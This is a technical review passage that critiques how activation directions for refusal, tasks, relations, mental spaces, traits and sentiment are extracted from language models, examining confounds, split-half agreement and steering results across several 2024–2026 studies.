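| Contrast | Cosine with "refused harmful minus answered harmless" |
|---|---|
| The same contrast, new samples | 0.92 |
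| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 0.10 |

The last two contrasts both aim to isolate refusal, but the cosine between their directions is only 0.28. Sampling error explains little of this, since repeated estimates of each direction had average cosines of 0.86 and 0.77. A more likely reason is that the prompts models refuse are not a random sample. The harmful prompts they answer may be milder or better disguised, and the harmless ones they refuse may contain alarming words.

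### Repeatable within a category, different across categories

For their main experiment, Joad and colleagues built 11 categories of request from four benchmarks. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that treat the model as human, are incomplete, have no determinate answer, or require abilities the model lacks. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

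They then repeated the extraction with two new samples of 32 prompts each. The average cosine between directions from the same category was between 0.956 and 0.990. Two of the categories have only 50 prompts to refuse, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14 prompts, which makes the cosines for those categories slightly too high. But samples from a pool of nearly 20,000 prompts still gave a cosine of 0.92. Sampling error is therefore much smaller here than in the earlier calculation, which assumed equal noise in every dimension.

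Directions from different categories agreed far less. Grouping the cosines that Joad and colleagues report for Gemma-2-9B gives these averages:

| Pairs of categories | Pairs | Mean cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety or content policy | 21 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both from the other four | 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One of each | 28 | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Sampling error can't explain these low values. If two categories shared the same underlying direction, the expected cosine between their estimates would be about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average cosines within each category. For crime and incomplete requests, the expected cosine is 0.98, but the actual cosine is 0.40. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also found a low cosine in the same model, 0.25, between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about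 the model itself.

Split-half checks like this, which researchers also use for sentiment directions, measure only sampling error. They can't detect a confound present throughout a category, because it appears in every sample and makes the direction more repeatable.

#### What the shared benign prompts contribute

The cosines across categories are also hard to interpret, because ten of the 11 directions use benign prompts from the same pool. Let $\mu_0$ be the mean activation of that pool, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the means of two categories. The directions are then

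$$d_A = \mu_A - \mu_0, \qquad d_B = \mu_B - \mu_0$$

If the three means are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The angle at $\mu_0$ is then 60 degrees, so the cosine between the two refusal directions is 0.5 even if the two categories have nothing special in common. Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4–0.6 as typical of their results, so cosines in this range are not evidence of a shared refusal component.

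The shared pool comes from the benchmark WildGuardMix, so directions for categories from other benchmarks may include differences in writing style between the benchmarks. The directions for safety requests in WildGuardMix and in CoCoNot, another benchmark, have a cosine of 0.66. The CoCoNot safety direction is closer to the direction for CoCoNot's questions without a determinate answer, with a cosine of 0.72. However, the benchmark isn't the only influence, because the CoCoNot safety direction has cosines of 0.81–0.89 with the directions for the four content-policy categories from a third benchmark, SorryBench.

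Joad and colleagues also checked whether the requests' topics could explain the differences. They sorted the requests into 18 subject areas and found that every category covered many of them, so topic is probably not the whole explanation, although the proportions of each subject still differed between categories.

A direction that combines the categories also depends on which categories are included. The average of all 11 directions, each scaled to length one, has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the CoCoNot safety direction, but only 0.60 with the direction for incomplete requests and 0.57 with the direction from XSTest, the fourth benchmark. This multi-source direction is therefore almost the same as one of the single-source directions, partly because seven of the 11 categories concern safety or content policy.

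### Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided many of these differences by writing matched requests. Their dataset contains 213 groups of four questions, such as these requests for a phone number:

| Reason for refusing | The model should refuse | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
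| Lack of knowledge | A character in an invented novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named resident of the user's building | The building's management office |

They used the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a copy of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended. For each reason, they subtracted the mean activation of the controls from that of the refused questions.

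The cosine between the two resulting directions was 0.70–0.79 at the layer where it was highest. It was 0.71 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with an average of 0.42 between safety and other refusals in Joad and colleagues' data. The studies used different layers and categories, but the difference suggests that unmatched prompts account for some of the earlier disagreement.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the common direction, halfway between the two, and a part at right angles to it. The common part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the remainder 0.32–0.39. These numbers follow directly from the cosine $\rho$ between the two directions:

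$$\text{common} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Even two orthogonal directions would have a common part of 0.71, so 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds.

#### What the controls rule out

Subtracting the control activations is the main protection against shared templates, because each refused question has nearly the same wording as its control, so the effect of that wording should largely cancel. Son and colleagues also compared the activations before subtraction. In Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.90 between the two refused questions and 0.94 between the two controls, and the controls were more similar to each other than the refused questions were at every layer of all six models. They take this to rule out templates as the explanation, but we would also expect this result if templates produced all of the similarity.

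The subtraction can't remove a confound that both pairs share. In the example above, both refused questions are about a person and both controls are about an institution. The instructions for generating the controls encouraged this by recommending public institutions for both reasons. Some of the alignment may therefore come from the difference between people and institutions.

#### Why transfer was lopsided

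Probes trained on safety refusals worked well on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals did poorly on safety refusals. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain this, but an additional cue in the knowledge questions can. Suppose both kinds of refusal shift activations by 2 along a common axis, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Knowledge refusals also shift them by 2 along a second axis, perhaps because the model recognises an invented name, and the noise there has a standard deviation of two thirds. The two differences in means then have a cosine of 0.71, and logistic regression gives these accuracies:

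| Training data → test data | Example | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge → knowledge | 0.96 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety → safety | 0.84 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Safety → knowledge | 0.84 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge → safety | 0.60 | 0.58–0.63 |

The knowledge probe relies mostly on the second axis, which doesn't help with safety refusals. Its cut-off is also too high for them, since its AUROC in the example is 0.78 but its accuracy is 0.60. Son and colleagues similarly suggest that safety refusals depend more on the common component. The asymmetry also appeared in two newer models and, for one of them, in a second dataset derived from XSTest.

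### The same effect from different directions

Joad and colleagues got similar refusal rates when they steered with each of their 11 directions. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, half of which it had refused without steering. With strong steering along any of the directions, it refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared "one-dimensional control knob".

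Very different directions can give the same refusal rate when each response is counted only as a refusal or a non-refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation exceeds a threshold. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are orthogonal, but adding 100 units of either raises the first coordinate, by 60 for the first and 80 for the second. If a rise of 50 is enough to trigger refusal on every prompt, both directions give a refusal rate of 100%. Venkatesh and Kurapath's earlier argument also applies, since directions can differ in any component that doesn't affect the output. If the output is a single tendency to refuse, then to first order directions can differ along 3,583 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions without changing it.

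The directions did differ in their effects when steering was weaker. At 60% of full strength, the seven safety and content-policy directions made Gemma refuse 96–100% of benign prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47–71%. In Qwen-7B, steering with the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates at about 50%, their starting level, even at full strength.

The reasons given in the replies also varied with the direction. When Gemma was steered with the direction for humanising requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. A language-model judge assessed Gemma's replies to 25 prompts per direction and found that all of those with the humanising direction cited its limitations, while 76% of those with the incomplete-request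 direction treated the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, where most directions, including the humanising one, mainly produced refusals on safety grounds.

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar refusal rates to a shared core of sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and compared the top 1,000 for each category. At layer 20, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. They also report 893 features common to all 11 lists, which is impossible if two of the lists share only 767. Lists this long may also include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, so the overlap is weak evidence for a shared core.

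Similar steering effects show that each of these vectors has a component that affects whether the model refuses, but the rest of the vector may encode a reason, a writing style or a confound. The effects therefore don't justify calling any one of the vectors "the" refusal direction. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random orthogonal vector of length one to steering vectors for five other traits, the trait scores changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. A 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), went beyond separate directions for separate categories and found multi-dimensional cones of directions that can all mediate refusal.

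### Orthogonal at one layer, aligned at a later one

Two directions can also have similar effects because later layers convert one into the other. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, extracted a harm vector for each of 11 categories from 100 matched pairs of requests. One pair, for example, consisted of a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis and a request for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes. They also extracted a general, multi-source vector from 100 pairs spread across all the categories, so it used no more data than each category's vector. They then subtracted from each category's vector its component along the general one.

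The remainder was orthogonal to general harm at that layer, but adding it to the activations for a harmless request usually made activations in later layers more similar to the general harm vector, and by more than random orthogonal directions did. For some categories, it also made the models classify harmless requests as harmful. Hate speech and adult content had the largest effects in all three models tested.

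The pooled vector therefore misses something that individual categories contribute, but part of what it misses could be general harm. Suppose one of the 11 sources in the earlier toy model has a concept component of length 2, where the average is 1. Subtracting that source's projection onto the pooled direction leaves a concept component of 0.27. Categories with unusually strong harm signals might likewise keep some of that signal after the subtraction.

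Vectors that made the model judge more requests harmful did not always make it refuse more often. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remaining vector for hate speech raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in 1.0% of cases. The vector for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

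## Tasks and relations across prompt formats and languages

Low cosine similarity between refusal directions doesn't show that a model represents one concept in several ways, because different reasons for refusing may be different concepts. A cleaner test keeps the concept fixed and changes only its presentation. For example, finding the opposite of a word is the same task whether the prompt is in English or French, and whether the model writes the answer or picks it from a list.

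*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) defines what it would mean for a representation $f$ to ignore presentation:

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } t \in \mathcal{T}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\mathcal{T}$ contains the changes that preserve the concept's meaning, such as a change of format. A full activation is unlikely to satisfy this condition, because a model has to represent the format to answer in it. A subspace of the activation, or the output of certain components, might come close.

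### Function vectors

A language model can infer a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that a single vector extracted from such prompts can make a model perform the task in other contexts, including ordinary text without examples. Because these vectors worked in such different contexts, they seemed to represent the task itself.

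Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven tasks: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. They presented each task in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French, and multiple choice in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each task in each format and used four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

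A function vector is a sum of outputs from a few attention heads. To choose the heads, the researchers broke the pattern in a prompt, for instance by changing the examples to "house → cold, eagle → small". They then replaced one head's output with its average output $\bar a$ on intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the correct answer $y$ became:

$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \text{broken prompt},\, a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{broken prompt})$$

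The heads with the largest average effect make up the function vector.

Function vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90 with each other, so the format affected them much more than the task did. Multiple-choice prompts that asked for the word itself still formed their own cluster, so having to answer with a letter was not the only cause of the difference.

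The cosines alone don't establish Opiełka and colleagues' conclusion that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" instead of "antonym". A function vector is an average activation, not a difference between examples with and without the task, so it includes everything its prompts have in common. Suppose each format contributes a vector of length 3 and each task one of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and a task's contribution is the same in every format. The function vectors for one task in two formats then have a cosine of 0.1, while those for two tasks in one format have a cosine of 0.9. In this example, subtracting each format's average over the seven tasks would make the vectors for one task identical across formats.

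One of the paper's experiments suggests that the vectors share something across formats. When the researchers copied average head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into broken open-ended prompts in English, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23. Copying in the opposite direction raised it by only 0.02.

### Concept vectors from heads that agree across formats

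Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent a task similarly in every format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of the 1,050 prompts. They ranked the heads by how well these similarities correlated with a table containing 1 for pairs with the same task and 0 for other pairs. A head that mainly encodes the format scores poorly, because most pairs of prompts in the same format have different tasks. They summed the outputs of the highest-ranking heads to form a concept vector.

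This method selects heads in which the confound is weak, rather than averaging over sources to cancel it. It still needs several sources, because with only one format, a head that encodes the format would not score lower for doing so. The selection did not remove the confound completely, since concept vectors from the same type of format still had an average cosine similarity of 0.55. The top five heads for concept vectors and the top five for function vectors did not overlap in any of the four models, although both kinds of head occur in similar layers.

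To compare how the two kinds of vector steer models, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed three examples of one task with two examples of English-to-French translation. The models usually continued translating, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the first task. After "salty", for example, Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability from antonym vectors.

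| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The tokens "su" and "dou" probably begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", so this function vector carried both the task and the language. The opening bracket comes before the letter in a multiple-choice answer. Across tasks and models, function vectors had the larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed.

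This was not a held-out-source test, because Opiełka and colleagues selected the heads using all three formats. They also chose the steering strength and the number of heads by the average effect across those formats. An additional experiment with mixed prompts in Spanish was closer to such a test. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, though the effects were smaller than in the main experiment.

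A more serious limitation of concept vectors is that they only strengthen a task already present in the prompt. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples. The search for heads that could repair a broken prompt also did not find the concept-vector heads, even when activations were copied between formats. The heads that represent a task most consistently are therefore not the ones that contribute most to performing it.

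### Five relations in three formats

Tang and colleagues, whose theorem on recovering a concept subspace appeared earlier, also looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B. They crossed five relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, with three formats: symbols, full sentences, and questions with answers. For each prompt they computed

$$v = h_{\text{few}} - h_{\text{zero}}$$

where $h_{\text{few}}$ is the activation at the last token of a prompt with examples, and $h_{\text{zero}}$ is the activation for the same query and format without examples. Because $v$ is a difference, unlike a function vector, some of the format's contribution should cancel.

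They then split $v$ into a part inside a concept subspace and a part orthogonal to it. To find the subspace, they measured how activations vary together with the vectors the model uses to output the correct answers, and kept the directions that account for 98% of this shared variation. At layer 30, the subspace had about 73 of the 4,096 dimensions.

The researchers measured grouping with the silhouette score, which compares an example's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

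| Part of $v$ | Grouped by relation | Grouped by format |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| Concept subspace | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| Complement | 0.022 | 0.173 |

The full vectors separate about equally well by relation and by format, but in the subspace they still separate by relation and hardly at all by format. Researchers hope for this result from a multi-source method. But it is unclear whether the prompts used to fit the subspace included all three formats, so we can't treat any format as held out.

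Tang and colleagues also report that when the same relation and examples were presented in different formats, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.98 within the subspace, 0.89 in the full activation space, and 0.79 in the complement. These numbers are hard to interpret without the cosine similarities between different relations, which might also be high.

#### What patching transferred

The patching experiments used a different dataset, which had 34 relations, and did not compare formats. The researchers ran the model on the same query twice, once after 12 correct examples and once after examples with shuffled answers. They then copied parts of the first run's activation into the second.

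| Part copied | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| Complement, 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace, 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Full activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |

With correct examples and no patching, accuracy was 66.0%. Tang and colleagues also replaced the subspace's content with that from a prompt about a different relation. The model then answered according to the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size.

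The subspace contains information that affects the answer, but this information may be the answer itself. In the main patching experiment, both runs had the same query. By layer 30, close to the output, a model given correct examples may already be preparing to output "Paris", and the researchers had fitted the subspace to answer words. Copying it could therefore supply "Paris" without transferring anything about capitals in general. The grouping by relation could also reflect the answers, because capitals resemble one another more than they resemble languages or occupations, whatever the format. Copying the subspace from a prompt with the same relation but a different query would help show whether it carries the relation or only the answer.

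The complement can also be useful. In another experiment, the researchers took the change in activation caused by the examples and added only the part in the complement to a prompt without examples. Accuracy rose from 39% with one example to 58% with 12, although adding the part within the subspace worked better.

### Averaging a concept over languages

Patching between languages makes it harder to copy the answer from the source prompts, because the word the model has to produce can differ from all of their answers. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *When Meanings Meet* to study EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model, at 26 points during its training.

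In one of their examples, the model is asked to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers first record activations while the model translates "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. They average these activations and insert the average at the last token of the Estonian word, from a middle layer onwards. If the model then answers "moulin", French for "mill", the average must contain the concept in a form that works for French. The experiment used 256 pairs of nouns and tested translation into English, Russian and Chinese.

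For translation from French to English, the average covered all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. Neither French nor English contributed to the average, so this is a held-out-source test for language, but the prompt format was the same throughout. The pairs also share languages, so they are not 42 independent sources. If the confound depended only on the language of the input word, there would be only seven. In the earlier toy model, averaging seven sources with unrelated confounds gives a cosine of 0.80 with the concept, compared with 0.96 for 42.

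For most language pairs, the patched model produced the intended word at least as accurately as when translating it normally. This was already true early in training, so Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concept representations emerge early. However, patching helped more when the output language was English than when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian.

The experiment also tested a single source, taking the activation from a prompt that asked the model to copy an English word. When the output was English, this source worked best early in training, though the multi-source average was not far behind. For Chinese and Russian output, the average did as well as the English source or better. Averaging helped in some cases, but one well-chosen source often did nearly as well, even though the average had the advantage of using many more prompts.

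#### Gains that were not better translation

Körner and colleagues had native speakers examine the outputs and found other explanations for some of the gains in accuracy after patching, so not all of the gains are evidence that averaging gives the model a clearer representation of the concept.

French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model answered "avocado" without patching and "attorney", which the dataset expected, with patching. Without patching, the model also tended to copy words that exist in both languages, such as French "tour", which means "tower". After patching, it gave the expected translation.

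Körner and colleagues attribute the first change to averaging, which they say removes meanings that a word has in only some of the languages. But leaving French out of the sources could be enough to explain it. None of the prompts for "attorney" in the other languages contained "avocat", and none of the prompts for "tower" contained the French word "tour", so the ambiguity may never have entered the patch. A single Spanish activation might have produced the same improvement.

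Patching also led to more wrong translations of the rarest nouns when the input was French or Spanish, probably because the model already translated these languages well and its representations of rare words matched less closely across languages.

### A subspace from one source that controlled the others

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides the strongest counterexample to dependence on the source. A "mental space" is a context in which something can differ from reality, such as a painting, a belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. A typical prompt states that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then ends with "Consider the cup." The researchers wanted to control which colour the model would give.

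They used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace to change a model's output while the model itself stays fixed. The columns of a matrix $R$ span the subspace. The method copies the component inside the subspace from a donor prompt's activation into the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + RR^\top(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Training adjusts $R$ until the model gives the donor's colour. The table shows how often this worked for paintings in Qwen2.5-3B, on examples not used in training.

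| Subspace | Share of answers changed as intended |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| Difference in means | 0.583 |
| One trained direction | 0.883 |
| Two trained directions | 0.967 |
| Four or more trained directions | 1.000 |

A random direction scored as high as 0.583, which shows that the donor's colour often transfers without a trained subspace, so methods should be judged only by their improvement over that score. The difference in means gave no improvement.

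Steele and colleagues next trained eight-dimensional subspaces on one type of context and tested them on others. They report that a subspace trained only on beliefs, or only on counterfactuals, also controlled the other types. They measure transfer with an index that is 0 for a random subspace of the same size and 1 for a subspace that works as well on other types as on the one it was trained on.

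| Model | Other types, answers changed | Index, 8 dimensions | Index, 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81–0.85 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.79–0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Random eight-dimensional subspaces changed only 28–38% of answers. Using two dimensions instead of four made transfer clearly worse in Qwen and Pythia but not in Falcon. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred worse than the others in all three models. A subspace trained on the past also worked on the future, which was not one of the original types.

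#### Why this case might differ

A function vector has to carry the right content from one format to another. A trained subspace only determines which part of the activation to copy, and the donor prompt supplies the content. The subspace can therefore transfer even when two types of prompt have different values along the same few directions, whereas a fixed steering vector would fail.

Extra dimensions can also help. Suppose that switching from reality to another context shifts activations by $c + a$ for beliefs and by $c + b$ for paintings, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are orthogonal and have equal length. Suppose also that only the shift along $c$ matters for paintings. A single direction trained on beliefs might point along $c + a$, which copies the whole shift for beliefs but only half of the shift along $c$ for paintings. A plane containing $c$ and $a$ copies all of $c$ in both cases. Training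 on beliefs alone could find this plane if the strengths of $c$ and $a$ vary independently across prompts.

The sources were also unusually similar. All the main prompts asked about the colour of an object, offered the same four colours, and followed nearly the same template. Only the words introducing the context changed. Going from open-ended questions to multiple choice changes much more, including how the model must answer. Steele and colleagues varied the wording within each type, and the colours remained readable. They report testing control of the output under varied wording only for paintings.

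Because the donor's colour was the intended answer, a subspace could have succeeded on every type by copying the colour rather than carrying the choice of context. Steele and colleagues tested this for paintings by using a donor with a different colour from the painting in the test prompt. The model usually gave the colour of the painting in the test prompt, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. This is good evidence that a subspace can select the painting without carrying its colour.

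In Steele and colleagues' control with paintings, the subspaces for the painting and for reality had almost no effect on each other's answers. They don't report the same control for transfer between types, such as from beliefs to paintings, so they leave open whether the subspaces for two non-real contexts would also separate under this stricter test.

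## Traits, emotions and sentiment in generated datasets

Most of the sources in the cases so far either existed already or differed in only one or two respects. A language model can instead write a single dataset that deliberately varies in language, genre and setting. If that variety could replace several independent datasets, researchers could extract directions for hundreds of traits and emotions with little effort. Whether it can depends on which confounds change along with the language and genre.

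### A thousand stories for each side of a contrast

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) released a dataset covering 1,036 contrasts chosen for relevance to AI safety, such as truthfulness and lying, or comforting and tormenting. They described each contrast in one or two sentences. Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, including diaries, news reports and fables. For each pair of stories, the model first created a setting and characters, then used them for both sides. This produced 1,000 stories per side of each contrast, just over two million in total, for about $500.

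The researchers extracted directions from six open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged each story's activations after the first 50 tokens, then took the difference in means between the two sides.

They also presented the same stories to the models in five formats, for example as plain text, as a user's message, or as the model's reply to a request for a story. Directions from different formats had average cosines of 0.90–0.98. The directions that changed most concerned how a reply is presented, such as verbosity or whether the model mentions its training, while those for comforting and tormenting hardly changed. This test rules out the format as the main component of most directions, but it can't detect confounds in the stories, because all five formats contain the same text.

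### What the opposite contributes

A difference in means depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. Suppose activations represent emotions by pleasantness and arousal, with calm at (1, −1).

| Calm compared with | Position of the opposite | Resulting direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Excited | (1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Bored | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) |

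The last two directions are orthogonal, although both come from good examples of calm. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat a direction as representing a pair of opposites rather than a single concept.

They contrast their approach with a 2026 study of emotions by Sofroniew and colleagues, which compared each emotion with the average of all the others. That average, and so the direction, depends on which emotions are on the list. In the example, comparing calm with anxious, angry, bored and sad might give an average opposite of (−1, 0) and a direction of (2, −1), which is mostly pleasantness. Comparing calm with each opposite separately and then averaging the directions has the same effect, so it doesn't isolate calm either.

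Naming one opposite makes the contrast explicit, but the direction from anxious to calm still combines pleasantness and arousal. Many of the 1,036 contrasts also set a virtue against a vice. Readers approve of truthfulness more than lying in both fables and news reports, and in both Russian and German, so varying the genre and language does not remove approval from the direction. Removing it would require a source in which truthfulness is less strongly associated with approval, or lying is approved of more, such as stories about kind lies and cruel truths.

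### Classification improves before the direction settles

Directions found from only eight stories per side classified new stories well, but two directions found from separate sets of eight were quite different. The ranges below cover three models.

| Stories per side | Median AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
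| 500 | Not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

A direction can classify well while it is still inaccurate, as a short calculation shows. Let $d$ be the difference that unlimited data from the source would give. Each estimate adds an error at right angles to $d$, and errors from separate samples are at right angles to each other. If two estimates have a cosine of $r$ with each other, each has a cosine of $\sqrt r$ with $d$, so a cosine of 0.42 between estimates means that each has a cosine of about 0.65 with $d$. If the groups are four standard deviations apart along $d$ and the noise is equal in every direction, such an estimate gives an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.998 for $d$ itself.

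The table also suggests how much the shared settings help. If the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of stories $N$, the agreement should be

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + a/N}$$

for some constant $a$. A value of 11 fits the first two rows, where the researchers sampled the two sides independently. The last row requires a value of about 2.75, and there they kept the two stories with the same setting together. Matching the stories seems to have reduced the error as much as quadrupling their number would have. Earlier, pairing appeared only as a way to make the groups alike. Here it also saves data.

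Directions tend to converge more slowly when the two sides of a contrast have similar vocabulary, as measured by word counts alone. The rank correlation is about 0.6 in each of the three models. Truthfulness and lying were among the slowest 5% in all three. A direction may therefore converge quickly because the two sides use different words, so fast convergence is a poor reason to trust it.

### Leaving out a language, a genre or a generator

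Scherbakov and colleagues next left out all the stories in one language, in one genre or from one generator, and extracted a direction from the rest. They tested this direction on the left-out stories and compared it with a direction extracted from those stories alone.

| Left out | Median AUROC | Median cosine |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
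| One generator | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The directions score almost perfectly on these tests, which use held-out sources. Changing the generator altered the direction more than changing the language or genre did, a difference that shows in the cosines but not in the AUROC values. Sampling error explains little of this, since directions from two sets of 500 stories from the mixed pool have a cosine of 0.994, and each generator also wrote 500 stories per side.

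The dataset covers 50 combinations of five languages and ten genres, but its text comes from only two generators. If each generator's direction is the sum of a common vector and a vector of its own, all at right angles, a cosine of 0.87 between the two directions implies that their average has a cosine of 0.96 with the common vector, which is good for two sources. However, both generators worked from the same descriptions, instructions and two sample stories, so the common vector includes any confound these introduced. The dataset's variety can replace independent datasets that differ in language or genre, but not one that someone else designed from a different idea of the trait.

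The researchers also looked for the traits in text that no one had written for the purpose. They scored 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from the web, and kept the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side of each contrast. A language model judged that 49–54% of these contained a marked passage expressing the intended side. Every contrast had at least one such example in each model. The change of source makes this a demanding test, but the measure is lenient because it examines only the top 0.1% of texts and ignores the examples the direction missed. Traits such as formality are also common in ordinary writing, so it is hard to tell how much the direction contributed without the corresponding rate for random texts.

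In the steering tests, each model's average score at its best layer and strength was between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen3-8B's responses became repetitive when the researchers steered towards the second side of a contrast, compared with 17% when they steered towards the first.

### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Agreement can stay low even when classification works. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, using human-written messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language had 100 pairs, four for each of 25 topics, and each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message on the same topic.

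They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure split-half agreement. They divided the fifteen topics at random into groups $S_b$ and $\bar S_b$, computed a difference in means from each, scaled both to length one, and averaged the cosine over 100 divisions:

$$r = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} \hat d(S_b)\cdot \hat d(\bar S_b)$$

Keeping the four pairs on a topic together prevents a shared topic from raising the agreement. These are the results for activations at the last token in four models.

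| Language | Split-half agreement |
|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 |

Logistic-regression probes nevertheless predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. For example, a Yoruba probe in the smallest Gemma 4 model was 62.5% accurate at a layer where split-half agreement was 0.101. Probes can beat chance despite low agreement because their accuracy measures whether some direction can separate the groups, while split-half agreement measures whether the method finds the same direction again with other topics.

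The agreement also gives a rough idea of how much more data each language needs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes that new topics resemble the old ones, a sample $m$ times as large has an agreement of

$$r_m = \frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Each half contained about 30 pairs. Raising an English agreement of 0.8 to 0.9 would take about 70 pairs per half, while raising one of 0.101 to the same level would take about 2,400. A researcher who judged the two datasets by accuracy alone could easily miss this difference.

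The order of the languages was the same in all 77 comparisons that the researchers could complete, but the cause is unclear. Models split Yoruba words into more tokens than Hausa or English words, and have probably also seen less Yoruba in training. Three languages are too few to separate these explanations. The individual values are also unstable. The agreement for Yoruba in the smallest model ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 with other choices of topics.

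#### A reproducible direction for sentence length

High agreement can also be misleading. In AfroLlama, a model adapted to African languages, the most reproducible Yoruba direction from activations averaged over all tokens had an agreement of 0.943 on the topics used to choose the layer. But its absolute cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997, so the method had reliably found the length of the messages. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where this absolute cosine was 0.15 or more, which left no usable layer for that combination of model, language and averaging method.

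They found this confound only because they checked sentence length. As with the refusal directions, split-half agreement alone could not have revealed it.

#### Several ways of producing the same language

The researchers also compared messages by native writers with other versions in the same language. Across Hausa and Yoruba, the median cosine with directions from native messages was 0.34 for human translations of the English messages, 0.40 for machine translations, and 0.76 for native messages machine-translated into English and back.

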